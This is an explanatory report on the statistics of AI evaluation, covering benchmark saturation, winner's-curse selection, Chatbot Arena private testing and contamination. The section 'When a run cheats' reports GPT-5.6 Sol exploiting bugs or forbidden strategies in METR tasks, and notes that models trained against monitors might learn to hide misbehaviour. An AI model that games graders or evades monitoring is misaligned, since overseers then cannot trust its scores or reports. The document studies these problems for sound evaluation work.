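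Williams and colleagues drew their conversations from a long period to cover more kinds of use and reduce seasonal effects. They now suspect that the most recent traffic would have given better forecasts. That is plausible, but a shorter window would cover fewer kinds of use and be more affected by seasons.

### How far back to look

Suppose the current rate of a misbehaviour is 30 per 100,000. A sample of 20,000 recent responses contains about six cases, which gives a standard error of about 12 per 100,000. Adding 180,000 older responses raises the expected count to 60 and cuts the standard error to about 4.

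The longer window is better only if the older responses had a similar rate. If their rate was 36, the pooled estimate would average about 35, which is 5 too high, but its chance error would be so much smaller that its total error would still be lower than the small recent sample's. If the older rate was 45, the pooled estimate would average 43.5, and its typical total error, about 14, would be larger than the recent sample's. The two windows are equally accurate when the older rate differs from the current one by about 13 per 100,000.

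A tester rarely knows this difference beforehand, though past data can roughly indicate it. She can forecast each earlier week using windows of different lengths and see which length came closest. The best length will probably differ between categories, because common misbehaviours need less data and some rates drift faster than others.

She can also avoid a sharp cutoff by giving each week a fixed fraction of the weight of the week after it. With 20,000 responses a week and a fraction of 0.8, the estimate is about as precise as one from 180,000 equally weighted responses, and the average response is four weeks old. With a fraction of 0.5, the precision falls to that of 60,000 responses, but their average age is one week. She can choose the fraction using the same trial on past weeks.

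### Partial pooling

**Partial pooling** moves a noisy recent estimate part of the way towards a longer-run average. Let *s*² be the sampling variance of the recent rate, and let τ² be the variance of the true rate between periods. The weight on the recent result is

τ²/(τ² + *s*²),

and the rest goes to the long-run average. When true rates vary a lot, the recent data get most of the weight. When the recent sample is small, the average does.

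Suppose the long-run rate is 30 per 100,000 and true rates typically differ from it by 10, so τ² is 100. This week, the tester finds 12 cases in 20,000 responses, a rate of 60. At the long-run rate, a sample of that size has a sampling variance of 150. This week's result therefore gets a weight of 100/250, or 0.4, and the estimate is 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 30 = 42. If the same rate had come from 200,000 responses, the sampling variance would be 15, the weight 0.87 and the estimate 56.

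The tester has to estimate τ² too. One way is to subtract the variance that sampling would produce from the variance of the observed weekly rates. If the observed variance is 250 and sampling accounts for 150, τ² is 100. But with only ten weeks of data, the 250 is so uncertain that τ² could be anything from zero to over 300. The estimate for this week would then range from 30 to 50.

Partial pooling reduces the average error over many weeks, but it also makes a real jump slower to detect. If a faulty update has doubled the rate to 60, an estimate of 42 understates the problem. A developer watching for faults should therefore look at the raw count as well. When six cases are expected, chance alone would produce 12 or more only about 2% of the time, so a count of 12 would justify reading those replies.

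Pooling data across model releases also needs more caution than pooling across weeks of the same model. The variation that Williams and colleagues found suggests that data from the previous model will often be useful, but will be most misleading in the categories where behaviour has changed most. Allowing a larger τ² at each release would give the new model's data more weight.

### Pooling across models and categories

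A hierarchical model applies partial pooling to many related quantities at once. It estimates each quantity along with the average and spread of the whole group, so estimates for quantities with little data depend more on data from the rest.

To forecast misbehaviour from Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's set of prompts that had caused trouble before, Williams and colleagues fitted a separate line for each category of misbehaviour, relating the failure rate on the prompts to the rate in real use. Each line had two unknowns, fitted to data from only three earlier models. For help with non-violent crime, the forecast for GPT-5.4 was 0.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 11.4. A hierarchical model would have pulled each category's slope towards the average slope, which might have prevented such an extreme forecast.

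METR faced a similar choice with its time horizons, because it normally fits a separate slope to each model's success curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) tests pulling these slopes towards their average. METR left out one family of related tasks at a time and predicted the results on it. The predictions improved as the pull got stronger and were best when every model had the same slope, which suggests that the differences between the models' slopes were mostly noise.

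METR calculates its margins of error using the same layered structure. It repeatedly resamples the families of tasks, then the tasks within each family, then the attempts at each task. This prevents similar tasks from counting as independent evidence.

Statisticians have also built Bayesian versions of the time-horizon model, which combine the data with prior assumptions about the unknown quantities. A commenter on one such attempt, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, considers adding uncertainty about how long each task takes people. The public data give only one time per task, so the results would depend heavily on the prior assumptions. Pooling can make good use of sparse data, but it can't supply the additional times needed to estimate this uncertainty.

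### When a benchmark stops separating models

A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score near its ceiling and the differences between them are too small to distinguish from noise. The ceiling distorts the trend even before then. If a benchmark's scores follow the logistic curve used in capability indices, a gain in capability might raise a model's score from 50% to 88%, and a second gain of the same size would raise it only to 98%. Anyone extrapolating from these scores would wrongly conclude that progress was slowing.

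Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 text benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29 of them. They divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by its standard error to get *R*. Their saturation index, e^(−*R*²), is 1 when the two scores are equal and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. They counted a benchmark as highly saturated at 0.7 or above, and 14 of the 29 reached 0.9.

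The number of saturated benchmarks depends heavily on how the standard error is calculated. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, the calculation uses the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself. Suppose the best model scores 90% and the fifth 88% on 10,000 questions. Treating these as 100 questions gives the 2-point gap a standard error of 4.4 points and an index of 0.82, so the benchmark counts as saturated. With all 10,000 questions, the standard error is 0.44 points, so the gap is clearly real and the index is almost zero.

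When Akhtar and colleagues tested this choice by using the full number of questions, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band (out of five), although the order of the benchmarks changed little (rank correlation 0.92). The study is therefore better evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than about how many have stopped being useful. The index also takes the best score so far as the ceiling, so it doesn't distinguish a test that models have mastered from one on which they have all plateaued at 30%.

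Of the benchmarks over five years old, 55% were saturated, compared with 43% of those under two, but the trend in the saturation index with age wasn't statistically significant. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because the index depends on the standard error, which is smaller when there are more questions.

Akhtar and colleagues recommend deciding in advance when to revise or retire a benchmark and publishing the spread of scores among the leading models along with the top score. A retired benchmark can still serve as a regression test.

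A test suite can become unreliable before every score reaches the maximum. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes its enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated. Few tasks were hard enough for Claude Opus 4.6, the model with the longest horizon at the time, so its estimate depended heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. Reasonable alternatives changed its 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by about 2. When METR changed the data in one check so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the curve no longer had to fit failures on easy tasks and could become steeper.

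### Linking old and new versions

Replacing easy tasks with harder ones lets a benchmark distinguish between models again, but scores on the old and new versions can't be compared unless something links them. Educational testers often keep some old questions in the new exam for this purpose. Suppose model A scored 60% on an old benchmark, and 65% on the 100 of its tasks that the new version keeps. Model B solves 80 of those 100 tasks and 220 of the 400 new ones, so it also scores 60%. Model B's total is no higher than model A's, but it scored 15 points higher on the shared tasks. With only 100 shared tasks, the margin of error on that gain is about 12 points, if the two results are treated as independent.

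Running the same models on both versions provides another link. Suppose two older models score lower on the new version, dropping from 60% to 50% and from 40% to 25%. A gap of 20 points on the old version then corresponds to 25 on the new one, and a later model that scores 60% on the new version would have scored about 68% on the old. Rerunning only one older model and assuming that every score fell by the same number of points would have given an estimate of 70% using the first model or 75% using the second.

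Linking periods through shared questions or shared models assumes that the questions are still as hard and the models still behave the same way. Old questions may have become easier for new models because the answers entered their training data, and a provider may have updated a shared model without changing its name.

The Epoch Capabilities Index links whole benchmarks through the models they have in common. A new benchmark's difficulty is hardest to estimate when it first appears, because few models do well on it and a score of 2% is weak evidence of exactly how hard a test is. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. Those estimates should improve as stronger models take the tests, so earlier index results may need revising even when nobody found a mistake in them.

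### Two revised series

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected an error in its time horizons, cutting those of recent models by up to 20%. The fitting program had included a penalty on steep slopes, which pulled every slope towards zero rather than towards the average and made all the curves too flat. This tended to overstate the 50% horizons of strong models and understate those of weak ones, so it also exaggerated the trend.

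If horizons double every four months, a 20% cut equals about five or six weeks of progress. The cut is small compared with METR's margins of error, which often extend a factor of two in each direction, but it matters to anyone who mixes old and new values. Suppose a model had a horizon of ten hours before the correction and eight after it, and a later model has a corrected horizon of ten hours. Comparing the first model's old value with the later model's corrected one would show no progress, even though the later model's horizon is 25% longer.

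METR had also changed its tasks in January. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the suite grew from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times its estimated horizon to 2.3 times. However, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated the times for the rest. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* keeps the results from both suites, along with the raw data and the code, so readers can compare results from the same suite.

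Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index changed more often, with nine versions in 2026. In January, the best models scored 50 or less, according to VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*. The top score was 63 in August and 53 in September, but the September figure came from a harder version. The same models show the size of the break:

| Model | July or August 2026 | Version 4.3, September 2026 | Change |
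|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 51 | −12 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 | 50 | −10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 47 | −12 |

The earlier scores come from two slightly different versions. Artificial Analysis (2026) published the scores for Fable 5 and Sol in July, then changed some of its graders in August before publishing the score for Opus 5 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Adding the average fall of about 11 points to a September score converts it only roughly to the old scale. For example, GPT-6 Astra scored 53 on version 4.3, which converts to 64, but it reportedly scored 61 at launch. This 3-point error is as large as many gaps between leading models.

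The revisions also affected comparisons between models. Astra led Sol by 4 points on version 4.2 and, days later, by 6 on version 4.3, although neither model had changed. The new version included a harder coding test, on which Artificial Analysis measured a 19-point lead for Astra. That test had a weight of 10%, so it contributed about 2 points to the overall lead.

Even a new grader can shift scores unevenly. The August update changed most models' scores by less than a point but raised Muse Spark 1.2's by 2.7. Testers can't always avoid changing graders, because providers withdraw old models. Artificial Analysis had to replace two graders for that reason earlier in the year.

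Keeping an index stable conflicts with keeping it useful. Artificial Analysis (2026) postponed changes so that the index would stay the same during several major launches, then revised it early because models were improving quickly. It also dropped GPQA Diamond, a science test, as saturated. By version 5.0 in October, none of the nine evaluations was in the same form as in January. Harder tests help a company choose a model today, but measuring a year's progress requires a link between the versions.

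### What a published series needs

Each result should include the versions of the benchmark, grader and scoring formula, along with the harness and its settings, because a change in any of them can look like a change in the model. For example, when Artificial Analysis revised its test of professional work in June, it gave agents up to 250 turns, added software to their working environment and introduced a panel of graders. A higher score afterwards could have come from any of these changes.

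Readers need to know when a test was run and when the usage it samples took place. A rate measured in December from conversations held in August describes August's users. For rates of misbehaviour, readers also need the number of responses and the number of cases, preferably for each kind of use. A rate of "30 per 100,000" could mean 6 cases or 600, and without separate counts for each kind of use, nobody can later reweight the total to a fixed mix of uses.

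Finally, the publisher should rerun some older models on each new version and keep their old scores beside the new ones. It needs at least three models, ranging from weak to strong, to estimate how the scale has shifted and stretched and to check whether a straight-line conversion fits. Ideally, it should do this before retiring the old version, while all the models are still available. Open-weight models are particularly useful because their developers can't withdraw copies that others have already downloaded. Artificial Analysis chose one, Qwen3, to play the customer in an earlier test partly so that it would remain available.

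## What happens to a metric once developers aim at it?

A benchmark can stop predicting behaviour in deployment even if it doesn't change. When a score affects sales and reputations, developers use it to decide what to train on and which version to release, and the resulting gains don't always carry over to real work. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. How much predictive value the benchmark keeps depends on how the developer raised the score.

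### Choosing the best of many variants

A developer can overstate a model's ability just by testing many variants and publishing the best score. The top-scoring variant is probably better than the average one, but luck probably raised its score too.

Suppose the variants' true scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation *s*, and the test adds an independent normal error with standard deviation *e*. On average, the best score among *K* variants exceeds that variant's true score by

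κ × *e*²/√(*s*² + *e*²),

where κ is the expected largest value among *K* draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derive a version that also allows for errors the variants share. They give κ as about 1.03 for 4 variants and 1.77 for 16.

Suppose a developer trains 16 variants of a coding assistant and publishes the highest benchmark score. The variants' true scores average 70% with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the benchmark has a standard error of 2 points, which is typical for 500 tasks. The published score will average 74.0%, but the chosen variant's true score will average only 70.8%. With 4 variants, the figures would be 72.3% and 70.5%, so the 12 extra variants add 1.7 points to the published score and 0.3 to the true one. A rival that tested a single model with a true score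 of 72% would usually rank lower, even though its model is better.

When developers keep whichever version scores best on a test, the score tends to overstate the improvement, especially if the test is small. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) estimates that the best of 20 attempts on 50 maths problems would typically appear to gain 6.2 points even with no real improvement. Hu and Tang measured the effect in a Qwen model that repeatedly wrote four new versions of its own instructions and kept the best one if it beat the current version. Every round used the same test items. With 16 items, the final score exceeded accuracy on 600 unused items by 13 to 20 points. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

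The top score on a public leaderboard is also the best of many, so some of it may be luck. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimate how much. They repeatedly draw a smaller random sample of the tasks, find the model that scores highest on it, and measure how far that score exceeds the same model's score on the whole benchmark. They then scale the result to the benchmark's full size. On SWE-bench Verified, two of 173 models tied for first at 79.2%, and the researchers estimated that luck accounted for 0.9 points.

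The record on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of the rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Those seven may still have been real improvements, because the previous record had also benefited from luck and part of the error cancels. But in the analysis, 13 models form a leading group whose order the benchmark can't determine. To check their correction, Xu and colleagues ranked models on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. Correcting the winner's score reduced its average error from 2.38 points to 0.73. Keeping the tasks secret wouldn't remove this error, because it comes from noise and not from anything the developers know.

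### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, people vote for the better of two anonymous replies to their prompt, and the site turns the votes into ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies could test many variants there in private and publish only the best result. The paper counted 27 variants that Meta tested privately between January and March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4. Google tested 10 in the same period, and the paper found none from academic laboratories.

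Several of the researchers work at Cohere, and they ran an experiment using its models on the leaderboard. They submitted two identical copies of one model, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. In a simulation, testing 20 variants raised the best rating by about 50 points. Elsewhere, the paper gives a gain of about 100 points from only 10 variants.

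LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputes much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It objects that the researchers chose the spread of ratings in the simulation arbitrarily, and it puts the real advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It adds that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, that in March 2024 it published its policy on testing unreleased models, and that any company may submit variants.

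The overlap doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that picks its best result is exploiting this kind of noise. For identical variants, *s* is zero and the formula reduces to κ*e*. The ratings in the experiment had standard errors of about 10 points, so the best of 27 identical copies would come out about 20 points too high. LMArena's 11 points would correspond to a standard error of about 5, which is plausible with more votes. A gain of 50 or 100 points would require either much noisier ratings or variants that really differ. If the variants differ, much of the gain would be real, in the sense that voters prefer the winner.

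New votes after release reduce the effect of luck on a model's rating. LMArena promised to mark a rating as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes if the company had tested more than 10 variants at once. Pooling those votes with 3,000 from private testing would still leave three fifths of an 11-point error, or about 7 points. Using only the new votes would remove the error.

Any real advantage with Arena voters would persist. The Decoder quotes Arena's operators calling it "a positive thing" if testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences. That is good for a buyer only if Arena voters like what her own users need.

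### What a retest can reveal

A developer can also raise a score by training the model on the test items, by tuning it to the test's format, or by training it in a way that rewards exploiting the grader. Retesting under changed conditions helps to distinguish these causes from one another and from lucky selection:

| Why the score is too high | New items, same format | Same skill, new format | Same answers, careful human grader |
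|---|---|---|---|
| Lucky selection | Falls slightly | Falls slightly | Little change |
| Training on test items | Falls | Falls | Little change |
| Tuning to the format | Little change | Falls | Little change |
| Exploiting the grader | Little change | Falls if the grader changes too | Falls |

The causes also affect forecasts differently. Lucky selection makes scores a few points too high but rarely reverses a large gap between models. A model trained on test items ranks too high, but the scores of models that haven't seen the items remain as informative as before. If every developer tunes to the format equally, the ranking may stay the same even though all the scores are too high. A model that exploits the grader can pass without doing the work, so its score may be unrelated to its usefulness.

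Training on test items, known as **contamination**, can be accidental. SWE-bench Verified takes its problems from public software projects that many developers use as training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark's tasks, with up to 15 turns for each. For some tasks, all three models reproduced the original human fix or exact details of the problem statement.

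OpenAI also found evidence that models do better on problems that were in their training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the instructions didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it had recalled the parameter from the project's release notes. Contamination therefore helps most where the tests are unfair, and a better programmer who had never seen the project could fail the same task. OpenAI doesn't estimate how many points contamination adds, and the amount probably differs between models, so subtracting a fixed number from every score wouldn't correct the leaderboard.

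Filtering the training data is only a partial solution. *BAITBENCH* (2026) cites studies in which paraphrased test items got past filters that look for matching text, and others in which test material reached models through datasets derived from a benchmark.

Singh and colleagues give an example of tuning to a format. When they raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a set of 500 Arena-style prompts with a language model as judge, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model gained little on other tasks. LMArena replies that this isn't evidence about votes in the Arena itself. Singh and colleagues note that ArenaHard has a 98.6% correlation with the Arena. But a correlation across existing models doesn't show that a model tuned to one would improve on the other, since tuning can break that relationship.

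### When a run cheats

When testers notice that a model has exploited the grader, they have to decide how to score the run. METR (2026) faced this problem in June, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol's detected cheating rate was higher than that of any other public model METR had tested in the same harness.

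| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

METR doesn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. The highest is far beyond the range in which METR's tasks give reliable results, and leaving out the cheating runs removes all the data for several informative long tasks.

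A model's success rate can depend heavily on how the tester counts cheating. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks, succeeding honestly in three, cheating in four and failing in three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success and 50% if the tester leaves those runs out.

How to score a run in which the model cheated depends on what the score is meant to predict. An employer who wants finished work should count cheating as failure, since a run that gets round the checks leaves her with nothing useful. For someone assessing what a dangerous model could do, counting the run as failure could understate the model's ability, because it might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Leaving out those runs assumes that the model would have done about as well on them as on the rest, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when tasks are hard.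 Fixing the loophole and running the task again would be more informative, though that takes time and the model may find another loophole.

METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol's software and research abilities weren't significantly beyond those of other leading models, but it based this on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. It also warns that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats. The cheating rate on a test therefore doesn't predict the rate in deployment, but testers should still report it beside the score.

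Measures of misbehaviour can become targets too. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI's monitoring had caught the model's misbehaviour, and that OpenAI avoids training its models against their written reasoning. A model trained until a monitor stops flagging its reasoning might be behaving better, or it might have learned to hide more of its misbehaviour. METR says it could become more concerned if future models showed much less misbehaviour, since they might have learned to evade detection.

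### How many datasets it takes to reach first place

The rule that combines scores affects how much cheating on individual tasks can gain. In their study of rigged benchmarks, Gordienko and colleagues counted the fewest datasets on which a developer would have to train a given model for it to reach first place. They assumed that training raises the model's score on the chosen datasets to 100% and changes nothing else. They did this for every model on two benchmarks, the MMLU knowledge test (22 models, 57 subjects) and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks (4,507 models, 24 tasks). The table gives the number needed for the median model, and for the median among the quarter of models with the highest average scores:

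| Rule | MMLU, all models | MMLU, top quarter | BIG-Bench Hard, all models | BIG-Bench Hard, top quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 16 | 6.5 | 13 | 9 |
| Median score | 23 | 9.5 | 12 | 10 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 18 | 12 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 21 | 22 | 18 |

Mean win rate, the average share of other models that a model beats on each task, was the hardest rule to manipulate. Suppose the leader beats 95% of the other models on the average task, and a middling model beats 50%. Training on a task can raise the middling model's win rate there to at most 100%, so it would have to train on nine tasks out of ten to tie with the leader. If models are ranked by mean score instead, and the leader averages 70% and the middling model 55%, training on a task to a perfect score adds 45 points to its score there on average, so training on a third of the tasks closes the gap. The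 model could train on fewer by choosing the tasks where it scores lowest.

Under pairwise majority, a model needs to match or beat each rival on only half of the tasks, so training on any half is enough. This explains the 29 and the 12 in the table.

Models near the top need the least manipulation to reach first place. On MMLU, training on five subjects could move two models past the existing leader under the mean score, but none under mean win rate. Mean win rate was also harder to manipulate when Gordienko and colleagues adjusted for how much room each model had to improve. They prove that finding the smallest set of datasets to train on is computationally hard in the worst case under mean win rate, but this offers little protection in practice, since their whole analysis of the two benchmarks, including the exact solutions, took about two hours on a laptop.

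The assumptions favour the developer, because leaked data may raise scores only partly and can make a model worse at other things. This makes the comparison between rules more useful than the exact counts. A rule that is hard to manipulate may still be a poor forecast. Mean win rate ignores the size of each lead and depends on which models are compared. HELM replaced it with the mean score in 2025, partly because of that dependence. An average weighted by one company's use may predict results there better, but if one kind of task has most of the weight, a developer who knows the weights can raise the average by training on only that kind.

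### Progress from aiming at benchmarks

Aiming at a test can also make models better. Quanta Magazine describes how a neural network's clear win on the ImageNet benchmark in 2012 set off a revolution in deep learning. Researchers then spent years trying to raise their ImageNet scores. Their models ranked in almost the same order when tested on new photographs, so the winning designs must have been better at recognising objects in general.

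According to the selection formula, the real share of the chosen variant's apparent advantage over the average variant is *s*²/(*s*² + *e*²). In the example with 16 coding assistants, that is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. Using 8,000 tasks instead of 500 would reduce the standard error to 0.5 points and raise the real share to 80%. With a large enough test, most of the top scorer's apparent advantage is a real improvement in whatever the test measures.

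Developers who improve the skills a benchmark measures may still be improving the wrong ones. In a simulation described in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), benchmarks give more weight to reasoning and coding than users' needs do, and less to communication, so companies that follow the scores invest in the wrong mix of skills. The researchers built this mismatch into the simulation, so it illustrates the mechanism but isn't evidence of how far real companies go wrong. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) adds that a shared benchmark can push competitors towards the same skills, when competition might otherwise have led them to specialise. A buyer with unusual needs would then have less to choose from, even if every product had improved.

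### What the remedies cost

Private test items make contamination less likely. OpenAI recommends having experts write new ones, as it did for GDPval, but acknowledges that this takes a lot of resources. Private items can still leak during testing. Singh and colleagues point out that a company that runs its own model for Chatbot Arena receives every prompt users send to that model. Private items also don't stop developers from choosing a model that scored well by luck, or from tuning a model to a format they know.

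The larger drawback of a secret test is that outsiders can't check it. OpenAI found the broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro by auditing the public tasks. If every task had been secret, only the test's owner could have found them. Secrecy also gives the owner more power over which models look good. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that companies have more reason to influence a benchmark's design as more money depends on the result.

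Confidential access to a model raises a similar problem. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the report. METR says OpenAI's review didn't change its conclusions, but that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information.

One compromise is to publish each set of test items when a new set replaces it. Outsiders can then look for faults, though only after people have relied on the scores. Somebody has to keep paying for new items, and the publisher has to make scores on each version comparable with scores on the previous one. The items may also need replacing often, given how quickly scores on SWE-bench Pro rose.

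Limiting submissions reduces how much a company can gain by picking its luckiest score. Singh and colleagues suggest allowing each company about three private variants at a time and publishing every score, with no withdrawals. For identical variants, the expected error of the best of 3 is 0.85*e*, compared with 2.0*e* for the best of 27. However, a limit gives developers less feedback, so they may release a worse variant. It also can't stop a company from testing hundreds of variants on its own computers if the benchmark is public.

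A developer can use several metrics and hold one back, so that nobody trains on it or uses it to choose between variants. If the other scores rise by 10 points and the held-back one by 2, most of the gain probably doesn't carry over beyond the metrics used in development. The held-back metric should use a different format and grader, since new items of the same kind wouldn't reveal whether the model was tuned to the format or exploits the grader.

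Holding back a test set means giving up data that could have improved the product, and a small set gives imprecise estimates. Hu and Tang found that scoring the first and latest versions on 64 unused items removed the average bias, but single estimates of the gain were still off by about 6 points. Reducing that to 2 points would take about nine times as many items, or nearly 600. The set also becomes less reliable with reuse, because each time a developer rejects a version for its held-back score and tries another, they are selecting on that score too.

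Outcomes after release are the most direct check on a metric, because the metric is supposed to predict them. In the first section's example, the new version of assistant A scored higher on the benchmark, but maintainers accepted less of its code. Accepted changes per benchmark pass fell from 0.55 to 0.49, which suggests the new version's gain was specific to the test. But this evidence arrives slowly, and only after people have used the worse version. Developers can also aim at the outcome. If a company rewards its assistant's developer for every accepted change, the developer could raise the count by splitting each fix into three.
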